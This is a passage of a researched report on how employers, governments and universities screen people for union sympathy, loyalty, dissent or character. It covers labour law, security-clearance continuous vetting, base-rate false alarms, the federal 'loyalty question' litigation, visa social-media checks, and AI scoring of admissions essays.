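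The two results may differ because few American employers filling entry-level jobs expect to face a union. The American experiment makes it harder to believe that most employers there are trying to keep union supporters out. Particular companies, such as those that have just faced an organising campaign, could still be using tests to do so. Neither experiment examined personality tests, which an employer might value because most résumés don't mention unions.

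Workplace data could make screening more precise. Bales and Stone (2020), in *The Invisible Web at Work*, reported that companies were already turning this data into a permanent "electronic resume" to track and assess their current workers. They wrote that this record can predict a worker's "union proclivity" and loyalty. They also warned that companies could in future share these records as workers change jobs, which would allow a subtle form of blacklisting, but they did not report any employers doing so.

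The evidence supports a narrower claim than Newman's. Some consultants and employers have tried to screen out union supporters, and some vendors present complaints about pay as a fault. For most tests in use today, nobody has proved the allegation that they are meant to exclude dissenters.

### Would wages fall for everyone?

Newman argues that keeping likely organisers out of a workplace harms the people who are hired, because they lose the better pay and conditions a union might have won. In his law review article, which the Institute for the Future of Work summarises in *Reengineering Workplace Bargaining*, he says tests also help employers avoid people who would push for higher wages without a union.

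The argument is plausible where screening prevents a union from forming. Frerick and colleagues cite research that links higher union membership to higher wages and less inequality. Screening could also lower pay where no union was likely to win, because some employers raise wages to discourage organising and would have less reason to do so if they had screened out the organisers. But if only a few companies screened, rejected applicants could organise elsewhere, so the effect on overall wages would depend on how many companies screened. Measuring that effect would require comparing wages at similar employers with and without such tests, and Newman cites no study that does this.

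### What labour law forbids

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector workers who act together to improve their pay or conditions, whether or not a union is involved. For example, it covers two warehouse workers who compare their wages. Section 8(a)(3) forbids employers to discourage union membership by discriminating in hiring, and in 1941 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Phelps Dodge* that this protects applicants.

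To win such a case, according to Bashor, the General Counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the Act, must show that the employer was hiring, that the applicant was qualified and genuinely wanted the job, and that hostility to unions contributed to the rejection. The employer can still win by proving that it would have rejected the applicant anyway.

In a 1995 Supreme Court case, the employer, Town & Country Electric, had refused to interview ten of eleven union applicants and dismissed the eleventh after a few days on the job. The Court held that the National Labor Relations Act can protect applicants even if a union is paying them to organise. The employer's treatment of union members was easy to see in that case.

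The Act also limits what employers may ask. An employer generally may not question an applicant about union membership unless she advertises it, for instance by wearing a union badge to the interview. The *Struksnes* rule, named after a 1967 Board decision, strictly limits polling employees about their union views, even when no election is scheduled. Newman wants the Board to treat personality tests as indirect polling and to ban most of them. He has a good case against a survey that a consultant sells as a way to find union supporters. A general test of agreeableness is harder to treat as a poll, because nobody has shown that it reveals what people think about unions.

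An employer breaks the law if it takes unusual steps to observe current employees' union activity, such as putting cameras in a break room after hearing rumours of a campaign. But it can usually keep using a system that it installed earlier for another reason, provided it doesn't direct it at organisers. As Frerick and colleagues point out, this rewards companies that start monitoring early. A heat map built from turnover figures and safety records would be difficult to challenge under this rule, since the employer would have collected most of the data anyway.

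### Why an algorithmic case is hard to prove

Suppose a nurse who once led an organising campaign applies to a hospital chain, takes an online personality test and is automatically rejected. She doesn't know her score, which answers lowered it or whether the test had anything to do with unions. Federal law does not require the hospital to tell her that it monitors or predicts union activity. Many consultants also avoid public reporting rules by advising employers without speaking to workers directly. Frerick and colleagues suggest that workers use credit-reporting law to find out more.

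Under the Board's usual approach, the General Counsel has to show that the employer knew about the protected activity and was hostile to it. If the software was given only her answers to questions about teamwork and authority, the hospital might also be able to say truthfully that nobody there knew about her organising.

Statistics alone would not solve this. Suppose an investigator obtained the test data and found that the test rejected union supporters at twice the rate of other applicants. If it rejected women or Black applicants at that rate, the figures could support a claim of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice excludes a legally protected group at a higher rate. In *Contractors' Labor Pool* (2003), a federal appeals court held that the Board cannot use this theory to decide cases about union discrimination. The nurse would need evidence of motive, so she would probably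 lose if the test excluded union supporters only as a by-product.

Her case could still succeed on circumstantial evidence. The Board can consider the timing of a decision, a change from past practice or changes in the employer's explanation. Her case would be stronger if the hospital had introduced the test a month after a union campaign at another site, or if the vendor's sales material promised fewer "disgruntled" employees. Bashor advises rejected applicants to keep their application materials and note any question about unions.

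### The Labor Board in late 2026

In an October 2022 memo on algorithmic management, Jennifer Abruzzo, then General Counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, warned that employers and their software vendors could break the law if an algorithm rejected applicants because of protected activity. She also urged the Board to presume that monitoring is illegal if, taken as a whole, it would tend to stop a reasonable employee from organising. An employer could answer by showing that it had a legitimate need and kept the monitoring as narrow as possible.

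The guidance lasted just over two years. The Board's list of *General Counsel Memos* shows the memo was withdrawn on 14 February 2025, after President Trump dismissed Abruzzo. The withdrawal changed the agency's priorities but not the Act or the Board's earlier decisions, so rejecting an applicant for supporting a union is still illegal.

The Board has since become more favourable to employers. Jackson Lewis (2026), a law firm that represents employers, reports that a third Republican member joined on 7 August 2026, giving the party a 3–1 majority until at least December 2027. Later that month the General Counsel, Crystal Carey, listed 13 areas where she wants the Board to reconsider its precedents, including compulsory anti-union meetings and the standards for protected activity, but not hiring tests. In September the new majority overturned a precedent for the first time, removing tests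 that had given workers some leeway if they lost their temper during protected activity, such as protesting about conditions (Law360, *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*).

According to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Legal Chief Calls for Lighter Policing of Workplace Rules* (2026), Carey also asked regional officials in February 2026 to cut back on cases about workplace rules where nothing showed that the rule had harmed workers or been enforced, citing the agency's limited resources. A case about a hiring algorithm would need data from both the employer and the vendor, and possibly an expert to interpret it. A rejected applicant can file a charge, but the agency decides whether to pursue it.

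## Loyalty and dissent in government hiring and security vetting

A private employer in the United States may not reject an applicant for supporting a union, but a government may lawfully keep its secrets from people it doesn't trust. Its investigators can therefore ask an applicant about debts, drug use and foreign relatives, and can keep checking as long as the person holds the job. The evidence they collect can also show whether that person disagrees with those in power.

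### Keeping secrets, loyalty to the state and loyalty to those in office

Officials vetting an employee may want to know whether she will keep secrets, whether she is loyal to the country, or whether she supports the people who currently run it. They often call the first quality reliability, though "trustworthiness" avoids confusion with the reliability of a test. A person can have one of these qualities and lack another. An analyst with gambling debts may love her country and still sell a document, while a colleague who keeps every secret may have a low opinion of the president.

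US security clearance rules concern trustworthiness and loyalty to the state. The Director of National Intelligence's 13 guidelines, in force since 2017, cover topics such as debt, drug use, foreign ties and allegiance to the United States. According to the guideline on allegiance, there is no positive test for allegiance, so officials look for warning signs such as support for sabotage or terrorism. Opposing the president is not one of these signs, and federal employees swear their oath to the Constitution.

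One source of data can serve all three purposes. Suppose an agency collects the analyst's public social media posts.

| What the agency wants to know | A post that would count against her |
|---|---|
| Will she keep secrets? | A photograph of her desk with classified papers in view |
| Is she loyal to the state? | An offer to help a foreign intelligence service |
| Is she loyal to those in office? | A joke about the president |

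A program that searches for offers to foreign spies can search for jokes about the president if someone changes its instructions, and the analyst would have no way of knowing they had changed.

The FBI uses the polygraph, or lie detector, to look for spies among its staff, but it has reportedly also used it to question some of them about loyalty to its director. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the bureau had asked senior employees, in interviews and polygraph tests, whether they had said anything negative about the director, Kash Patel.

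### What continuous vetting checks

Until recently, the US government typically reinvestigated people with top secret clearances every five years and those with secret clearances every ten. In 2013 Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a secret clearance, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. The Navy had granted his clearance in 2008 and police had arrested him in 2010 for firing a gun in his apartment, but his next investigation was not due until 2018.

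Continuous vetting replaces these periodic reviews with ongoing automated checks. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, checks people's names against criminal records, terrorism databases, credit reports, reports of suspicious financial transactions, foreign travel records and public records such as court filings. A new arrest or a large unpaid debt produces an alert. Staff check whether the alert concerns the right person and is serious enough to pursue. If so, an investigator gathers the facts and an adjudicator decides whether the person keeps the clearance.

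The Defense Department finished enrolling its cleared workforce in continuous vetting in 2021. In 2024 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency began adding people in "public trust" jobs, who may handle sensitive material such as tax records without seeing classified information. Since 2016 agencies have also been allowed to collect public social media posts for clearance investigations, though they may not demand passwords.

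By June 2026, DCSA was using AI for part of this work. An official described software that makes "little tiny decisions" and then brings the result to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). These could include whether two records belong to the same John Smith. Such decisions matter more if the software can close a case by itself, because a human who reviews only what it passes on will not see what it wrongly dismissed. The official did not describe a loyalty score, and no public evidence shows that DCSA computes one.

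### Software that reads language and mood

While records show what someone has already done, insider-threat programmes try to identify, before they act, employees who might leak, steal or attack. Agencies monitor employees' activity on classified networks, including the files they open and the messages they send. Software can compare each employee's activity with their own past behaviour or with that of colleagues.

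A language tool might count angry words in an employee's e-mails. Suppose she normally uses four per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of one from month to month, and then uses eight in one month. That is four standard deviations above her usual level, enough to trigger almost any alarm. An investigator could not tell from the count alone whether she was planning to steal files, going through a divorce, or complaining that a contractor had overcharged the government.

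Researchers have also tried to build risk scores from managers' observations. *Identifying At-Risk Employees* (2012), by Greitzer, Kangas and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, lists 12 warning signs for a model of insider risk, including disgruntlement, difficulty accepting feedback, confrontational behaviour and disregard for authority, as well as stress and absenteeism. The researchers trained the model to match the judgements of human resources experts, so its scores show which employees those experts would worry about, but not whether those employees are more likely to betray secrets.

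Brown, Watkins and Greitzer's *Predicting Insider Threat Risks through Linguistic Analysis of Electronic Communication* (2013) proposed using the words in employees' messages to identify personality traits such as high neuroticism and low agreeableness. This would treat disagreeableness as a security risk, even though someone who is blunt with colleagues can still handle documents carefully.

Agencies have a reason to look for disgruntlement. In a 2017 study for the Defense Department, Katherine Herbig identified it as one of the motives of Americans who spied, along with money and divided loyalties. But she counted only 209 such people between 1947 and 2015, too few to train a screening program with much confidence, and most disgruntled employees never become spies.

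### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agency vets 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real threats. Its test catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Real threats | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The test looks accurate, but fewer than 1% of the people it flags are threats, or about one in 112. The general formula is

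share of flags that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where s is the share of threats that the test catches, p is the share of threats in the population and f is the rate of false alarms. The false alarms swamp the correct flags because p is so small. For half of the flags to be correct, the agency would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

Continuous vetting makes the problem worse if each check is a new chance for error. A tool that ran every month and made independent errors at the same rate would flag about 114,000 innocent people at least once in a year. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since the same unusual people may be flagged repeatedly. Fewer people would then be affected, but they would come under suspicion more often.

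The National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, made a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined giving polygraph tests to 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and compared two settings of a fairly accurate test.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
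| Lenient, to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

On a strict setting, polygraph screening wrongly flags about 200 innocent people for every spy it catches, while a lenient setting misses most of the spies. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying. His spending was a better clue, since he had paid about half a million dollars in cash for a house.

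Defenders of screening can reply that a flag only prompts a further check. If investigators applied a second, independent test of the same accuracy to everyone flagged in the first example, about 81 threats and 100 innocent people would remain, a manageable list. The Council also accepted that polygraph testing might deter some spies and prompt confessions. The case for rechecking is strongest when a flag is based on records, because a clerk can confirm within minutes that an arrest report concerns someone else with the same name. An employee flagged for anger or disloyalty has no comparable document to produce.

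The agency also has trouble learning from its mistakes. It doesn't know how many threats it has missed, so it cannot calculate what share it catches. If it removes people because they were flagged, nobody finds out whether they would have done harm.

### Whether critics and whistleblowers are likelier to be flagged

If a test flags critics more often than their colleagues, critics will make up a disproportionate share of the false alarms. Suppose one employee in 20 openly criticises the agency, and the test flags innocent critics at three times the rate of other innocent employees. Critics would then account for about 1,360 of the 10,000 false alarms, instead of the 500 expected if the rates were equal.

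No public study measures whether automated monitoring flags people who have lawfully reported wrongdoing more often than similar colleagues who have not. Researchers would need to compare alerts for the two groups, and agencies keep that data secret. The main reason to expect a difference is that the warning signs chosen to find leakers can also fit dissenters, so the system could penalise dissent unintentionally. An engineer who keeps objecting to a faulty design could easily seem confrontational, disgruntled and resistant to feedback. If she copies files to support a complaint to an inspector general, software that monitors downloads could flag her for possible theft.

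In some cases, officials have treated dissent as a security matter without using software. In 2022 the FBI suspended the clearance of Marcus Allen, an employee who had sent colleagues material disputing official accounts of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The bureau cited doubts about his allegiance to the United States, then restored the clearance in 2024. That year Empower Oversight, a group that represents whistleblowers, published records showing that FBI investigators had asked an employee's co-workers whether he voiced support for Donald Trump or objected to COVID-19 vaccination.

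In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance held by Chris Krebs, formerly the government's top election security official, partly because Krebs had denied that the 2020 election was rigged. Trump gave this reason in the order itself, so this is a clear case of openly penalising dissent.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that Trump appointees had told Environmental Protection Agency managers that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was using AI to search staff communications for language hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency denied it. Without the software's instructions or output, the claim remains an allegation.

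A 2012 presidential directive forbids officials to take away someone's access to classified information in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing. But since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, courts have mostly refused to second-guess decisions about who gets a clearance. So an employee who suspects that her complaint prompted an alert must usually rely on reviews inside the government.

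### The federal "loyalty question"

Most government jobs do not require a clearance, and for more than a century Congress has required agencies to fill career posts on merit. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new federal hiring plan, and on 29 May the White House and OPM, the government's personnel office, issued the Merit Hiring Plan. It added four short essay questions to applications for jobs at grade 5 or above on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale.

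Three of the questions covered commitment to the Constitution, government efficiency and work ethic. The fourth, reproduced in PEER's *Merit Hiring Plan* (2025), asked how applicants would advance the president's "Executive Orders and policy priorities" in the job. Applicants had to name one or two orders or initiatives "that are significant to you" and explain how they would help implement them. Critics soon called this the loyalty question. PEER, which represents public employees working on environmental issues, objected to the plan.

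Applications for some career federal jobs included a question about President Trump's executive orders. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Federal Job Seekers Will Be Quizzed on Trump's Executive Orders*, applicants for top political jobs faced a similar question as a loyalty test. A president can expect political appointees to share his aims, but the career jobs with the question included nurse, crane operator, meat cutter and air traffic controller.

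OPM softened the plan within a month. In guidance dated 23 June 2025, it told agencies that answers were optional and would not be scored, though applicants should be encouraged to "thoughtfully address each question". The hiring manager would read the answers, as would the agency's leaders if the manager recommended the candidate. OPM told agencies not to use the answers as an ideological test. An OPM spokeswoman said the questions were never meant as a "litmus test", according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires*. The Office of Special Counsel, which polices federal hiring practices, told PEER that the guidance had resolved its concerns.

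Later instructions gave political appointees a larger role. In October 2025 the president required agencies to set up hiring committees that included senior appointees, and under further guidance, those appointees were to use their own judgement instead of routinely approving others' choices. In *Breaking Down the New Memos on Federal Hiring*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, had warned that political approval of hiring could blur the line between career staff and partisan appointees. In spring 2026 OPM confirmed that agencies had to include the essays but had to let applicants skip them (OPM, 2026).

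**No public evidence shows that software scored the answers.** OPM's guidance ruled out any scoring, and the unions that sued over the question described political appointees reading the essays. Applicants had to confirm that they had not used AI to write their answers, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The loyalty question is relevant to automated screening because it collected evidence of political views on a large scale, in a form that software could easily process.

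### What the question did to applicants

Three unions, led by the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), sued OPM on 6 November 2025 in *AFGE v. Kupor*, named after the agency's director, Scott Kupor. By then, the question had appeared in more than 5,800 job advertisements. It eventually appeared in more than 70,000, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration's Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), a statement from one of the legal groups representing the unions.

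AFGE's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Stay* (2025) summarises the unions' most detailed evidence, which came from statements by four federal workers using pseudonyms. One of them, a statistician, had lost her job at the Department of Education and then saw an almost identical post advertised with the loyalty question. She read all 198 executive orders issued by then and chose one on charter schools and school choice, which had nothing to do with the job. Because she opposed the policy, she wrote only about the parts she could discuss favourably.

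A reader would have learned little about her loyalty from her essay. A supporter of the president and a worried opponent could both write a favourable answer, much as a CVS applicant can guess which answer about authority is safer. The question measured willingness to give the answer that those in charge seemed to want, which is closer to compliance than to loyalty.

Two of the other workers did not apply for jobs whose applications included the question. One, a military veteran, thought it violated the principles she had served to defend. The other, an employee of the Department of Veterans Affairs, did not think he could answer honestly without hurting his chances. The question therefore deterred some dissenters from applying, and because they never appear in an agency's records, checking how it treated its applicants would not reveal the effect. Four statements chosen by the unions are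 not enough to show how common this was.

### The constitutional arguments

The First Amendment limits what the government may demand of people as a condition of employment. In their brief, the unions made four arguments under it:

- **Patronage.** In *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the government may not base hiring on political belief unless it has a vital interest in doing so. An earlier case, *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), asks whether political belief is an appropriate requirement for doing the job well. The unions argued that it was irrelevant to the jobs in question.
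- **Viewpoint discrimination.** Officials who could read the essays and had wide discretion in hiring could favour the president's supporters.
- **Compelled speech.** Applicants who feared that a blank answer would count against them felt forced to discuss politics.
- **Chilled speech.** Others hid their opinions or stayed away.

The last two arguments do not depend on proof that an agency rejected anyone for a disloyal answer, which helped the unions because rejected applicants would rarely know why. The unions also argued that OPM had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids arbitrary agency decisions, by never explaining what the question was for if nobody was to score the answers. An OPM official had told agencies in a training session that having the information before a final job offer was "a very specific priority for this administration".

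Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over 'Loyalty Question' in Trump Hiring* (2025) quotes Kupor's reply that the essays were "strictly optional". The government could also say that civil servants must carry out an elected president's lawful policies, whatever they think of them, and that an employer may ask how they would do it. This is a reasonable defence of a question about implementing a particular policy, but it doesn't explain why applicants had to choose policies that were personally significant to them. In *Trump's 'Merit Hiring Plan' Has a First Amendment Problem* (2025), Ascher and Harris had already argued that the question was unlawful.

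### The September 2026 stay

Judge George O'Toole heard arguments in the case in Boston on 11 March 2026, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Worker Unions Ask Court to Force Loyalty Question Ruling* (2026) reports that in June the unions asked an appeals court to order him to rule, complaining that he had "failed to act at all".

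On 11 September O'Toole granted a stay, which suspends the question nationwide while the case continues. According to *Court blocks OPM 'loyalty question' from use in agency job applications* (Bracken, 2026), he found that the unions were likely to show that the government had "no legitimate governmental interest" in asking applicants for civil service jobs about their political beliefs, and that the question was "not narrowly tailored". He also held that one of the pseudonymous workers had reasonably read the question as a request for her personal political views, which was enough of an injury to give her standing to sue. OPM had seven days to notify the agencies that had used the question.

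O'Toole found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had, according to *Judge halts 'favorite EO' question on federal job applications* (Wagner, 2026). OPM nevertheless told agencies on 18 September to disregard those answers, as AFGE notes in its list of cases. The list, which runs to 2 October, records no appeal, though the government still had more than a month to file one. The ruling is preliminary, so O'Toole could reach a different conclusion after hearing the full case.

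OPM has since replaced the question. *Following court order, OPM replaces "favorite EO" question for jobseekers* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the new one is less about applicants' politics and more about their ability to follow instructions. A civil servant who disagrees with a policy but would carry it out faithfully can answer the new question honestly. The change moves the test from loyalty to compliance, which an employer has a better reason to want. It may also discourage people who would refuse an unlawful instruction, depending on how officials read the answers.

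### AI in federal hiring since August 2026

While the loyalty question was still in use, OPM was encouraging agencies to use more AI in hiring. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) describes guidance that Kupor sent to department heads on 27 August about which uses of AI count as "high impact" under federal policy. For those uses, an agency must test the tool before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it for harm.

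The policy presumes that AI is high impact when it serves as a "principal basis" for decisions about federal employment. OPM concluded that tools for evaluating applicants generally do not meet this definition. It reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data, examines the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's review becomes the basis for the decision.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer instructions but called this conclusion the memo's "most striking example" of a worrying approach. An agency may not have to test an AI tool before using it to summarise an applicant's file and recommend a decision, even though the tool's output is likely to influence that decision.

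Suppose a tool ranks 400 applicants for a post and an official carefully reads the top 20 files. She may have reviewed those 20 independently, but the tool effectively rejected the other 380. OPM's reasoning is sound for files that an official examines, but applying it to unopened files would remove the safeguards where the software has the most influence.

The memo covers tools that evaluate applicants and review their files before an offer. It contains no instruction to assess loyalty, but until September those files could include answers to the loyalty question. There is no public evidence that an agency used such a tool on the essays. If one had, a summary that mentioned an applicant's lukewarm answer could have influenced the decision even if the tool did not score the answer.

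Federal officials also planned to test AI interviews, using a platform called CodeSignal, on applicants to the Tech Force in September 2026, according to *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* (Jacobs, 2026). The Tech Force recruits technology workers from private companies for two-year government posts. No evidence suggests that the interviews measure political views. The personality studies of recorded interviews are a reason for caution if agencies ever use AI interviews to judge traits as well as technical skill.

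### Measuring loyalty to the Communist Party in China

China's ruling party openly expects loyalty from its members, so there is less need to infer a hidden aim. In July 2022 The Times of London reported that an artificial intelligence institute in Hefei had described software that analysed party members' facial expressions and brain waves while they studied party material. The institute said the results could strengthen members' determination to "listen to the party and follow the party". It had tried the system on 43 party members in its own research team. It deleted its post after the post attracted attention.

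This is a documented claim about research, but it doesn't show that the system worked or that any employer used it to select people. Brain waves may partly indicate whether a person is paying attention, but a bored loyalist and a bored sceptic could produce similar readings, and an opponent might study a speech closely to find its flaws.

A simpler system, the phone app Xuexi Qiangguo, had already reached many more people. Launched in 2019, it awards points for reading articles and watching videos about Xi Jinping and the party. The New York Times reported that some employers ranked workers by their points or punished those who earned too few. The score measures compliance fairly directly, since users earn points whether or not they believe the material.

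*China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) found that a police app in Xinjiang directed officers to investigate people who used unusual amounts of electricity, avoided their neighbours or often used the back door. Although the app was used for policing rather than hiring, it shows how broadly a government can define suspicious behaviour when it considers false alarms a minor problem.

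### Visa applicants' social media

American border officials look for some of the same signs of disloyalty in noncitizens. In 2017 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked companies for software that could predict whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society" or intended to commit a crime. Fifty-four computer scientists and other experts objected that no such software could work, because nobody had defined a positive contribution in a measurable way and terrorist attacks are too rare to predict. ICE dropped automated prediction from its plans in 2018 and decided to use human analysts.

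404 Media reported in 2023 that ICE had used a system called Giant Oak Search Technology to search people's online posts, including for content "derogatory" to the United States, and rank the results for an analyst. Criticism of a country is an ordinary part of political debate, though it can sometimes accompany a threat to that country.

US Citizenship and Immigration Services had already tested social media checks in pilot schemes. In a 2016 internal review, it found that applicants' accounts rarely produced clear links to security concerns, even for people whom other checks had identified as possible threats. Staff also had trouble confirming that an account belonged to the applicant. Language models can now read far more posts in far more languages, so the checks may have become cheaper and more thorough. But they still face the problem of base rates, and interpreting a post correctly,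 even a sarcastic one, doesn't establish whether its author is dangerous.

In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. The effort was called "Catch and Revoke". In June the department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public, and instructed consular officers to look for hostility towards American citizens, culture, government or founding principles. In December it extended the review to applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas.

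Support for a terrorist group is at least related to security, but the instruction makes hostility to a government an explicit ground for scrutiny, and that is much closer to dissent. The instruction doesn't establish how much of the review AI performs, and the department has not published the tools' instructions or error rates.

The best evidence about how officials chose students comes from a lawsuit by university teachers, *AAUP v. Rubio*. At the trial in July 2025, an ICE official testified that analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hostility to Israel. People, rather than software, largely did this work. In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech.

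Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, lost her visa in March 2025, a year after co-writing an article in the student newspaper that criticised the university's response to demands about Israel. Immigration officers arrested her on the street and held her for about six weeks. No public evidence shows that AI flagged her, but her case shows what can happen to someone flagged for political speech.

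False alarms are also harder for visa applicants to correct than for federal employees. A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of 400,000 student visa applicants would cast suspicion on 4,000 people. A federal employee who is flagged can usually explain herself to an investigator, but a student refused a visa at a consulate may get little explanation, and American courts rarely review the decision. Students can reduce the risk by deleting their political posts before they apply, or by not posting about politics at all.

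## Scoring character in schools and university admissions

Many universities judge applicants' character, though they rarely test loyalty. Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, cite a survey in which 70% of admissions officers called personal qualities an important factor in choosing students. Officers look for these qualities in essays, recommendation letters and interviews. Behaviour in class also matters, because teachers write the letters and set the grades.

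Columbia University began asking applicants for a personal essay about a century ago, after admissions based mainly on test scores had increased its share of Jewish students. Admissions officers judged the essays for "good character" and did not have to explain their decisions, which critics say let the university reject qualified Jewish applicants. Lira and colleagues wanted a method that outsiders could check, so they trained software to score seven named qualities separately.

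### How the software learned to find teamwork

The study used 309,594 applications submitted in 2008 and 2009 through the Common Application, a form that many American universities share. Each included an essay of up to 150 words about an activity or a job. Five trained research assistants marked each quality as present or absent in 3,131 of the essays, most of which only one assistant read. Thirty-six admissions officers did the same after brief training, and two officers read each essay.

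Lira and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model already trained on general text, by adjusting it to match the human marks. For each quality, the model estimates the probability that a human reader would mark it as present. Words such as "captain" and "president" raised the leadership score.

The table gives agreement between people as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The last two columns give the correlations between the model's scores and the human marks.

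| Quality | Agreement among assistants | Agreement among officers | Model and assistants | Model and officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial purpose (helping others) | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Leadership | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Learning | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Perseverance | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Intrinsic motivation (enjoying the activity) | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
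| Teamwork | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Goal pursuit | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

The officers often disagreed, even though they all used the same definitions. They had less training than the assistants, and their universities may have had different priorities. The model matched the officers better than they matched each other, probably because it learned what they had in common rather than their individual quirks. But it also gave an extremely high score for prosocial purpose to the sentence "I donated heroin to the children's shelter", so its agreement with readers doesn't show that it understands essays.

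### What the essay scores predicted

About 78% of the students in the main sample graduated within six years. For a randomly chosen graduate and non-graduate, the seven scores from the officer-trained models would rank the graduate higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding test scores, activities and family background raised this to 69%.

Each quality added little by itself. For a student with a 78% chance of graduating, a teamwork score one standard deviation higher goes with a chance of about 79%, with everything else equal, while test scores one standard deviation higher go with about 84%. Graduation was also the only outcome available, and it doesn't distinguish a student who challenged her professors from one who never spoke in class if both finished.

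Differences between demographic groups were small, averaging about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for standardised test scores. The main exception was prosocial purpose, on which women scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than men. If equal numbers of men and women applied and a university kept the top half on that score alone, it would keep about 55% of the women and 45% of the men.

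Lira and colleagues cite a study of University of California applicants that is less reassuring about fairness. The content and style of the applicants' essays correlated more strongly with household income than their SAT scores did. Lira and colleagues suggest that personal qualities are spread more evenly across social groups than essay topics are, but the essays in their own study were also much shorter. They warn that applicants would start writing for the software if universities relied on it, and that wealthier applicants would probably do this better.

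### Whether any of the qualities reward independence

Of the seven qualities scored, prosocial purpose and teamwork reward cooperation most directly. An essay shows teamwork if the applicant works with other people, learns from them or values what they contribute. Leadership can mean holding a post such as team captain, which often depends on the approval of a coach or classmates. Both rebels and conformists can show the other four qualities. None of the seven rewards questioning a rule, defending an unpopular opinion or refusing to take part.

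Dissenters could still score well under this scheme if they bring others with them, but those who object alone are less likely to. A student who organised her classmates against an unfair dress code might score highly on leadership, teamwork and prosocial purpose, while one who resigned alone from the school newspaper because the head teacher had censored an article might show none of the seven qualities.

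There is little evidence that such software selects for conformity. Lira and colleagues did not compare their scores with a measure of agreeableness, or with how students behaved when they disagreed with a group. Essays with higher teamwork scores were slightly less likely to be marked as prosocial, although both qualities involve cooperation. Any preference for conformity would be a by-product of looking for students who help others and work well in teams.

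### Harvard's personal rating

Human readers can use vaguer criteria than the software does. Harvard's admissions officers give each applicant a "personal rating", usually from 1 (best) to 4. The rating became public through a 2014 lawsuit in which Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to affirmative action, alleged that Harvard discriminated against Asian American applicants. According to The Harvard Crimson, the university said its officers considered "humor, sensitivity, grit, leadership, integrity, helpfulness, courage, kindness and many other qualities".

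This list includes traits of both cooperation and independence, such as helpfulness and courage. A reader might give a good rating to a student who goes along with others or to one who stands up to them, and a single number cannot show which trait the reader rewarded. For years the written instructions described a 1 as "outstanding" and a 4 as "bland or somewhat negative or immature", with little further guidance. The word "bland" suggests that a quiet conformist could also get a poor rating.

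Asian American applicants to Harvard received weaker personal ratings on average. Excluding recruited athletes, 18% of Asian American applicants received a strong rating of 1 or 2, compared with 22.6% of white applicants. Yet alumni interviewers gave the two groups strong ratings about equally often. The U.S. Department of Justice (2018) called the personal rating "vague" and argued that Harvard considered race when assigning it. Harvard's officers denied this.

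A federal judge ruled for Harvard in 2019. She found that most of the gap probably came from recommendation letters and other differences in what applicants submitted, but that slight unconscious bias was possible and nobody had fully explained the gap. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in its 2023 decision barring race-conscious admissions.

By then Harvard had rewritten its instructions. The Harvard Crimson (2018) reported that in the version for students applying in 2018, a personal rating of 4 indicated "questionable or worrisome qualities of character". Officers could no longer consider race in this rating, and they were told to credit "particularly reflective" applicants and traits "not always synonymous with extroversion". This helps quiet students, who may or may not be willing to dissent.

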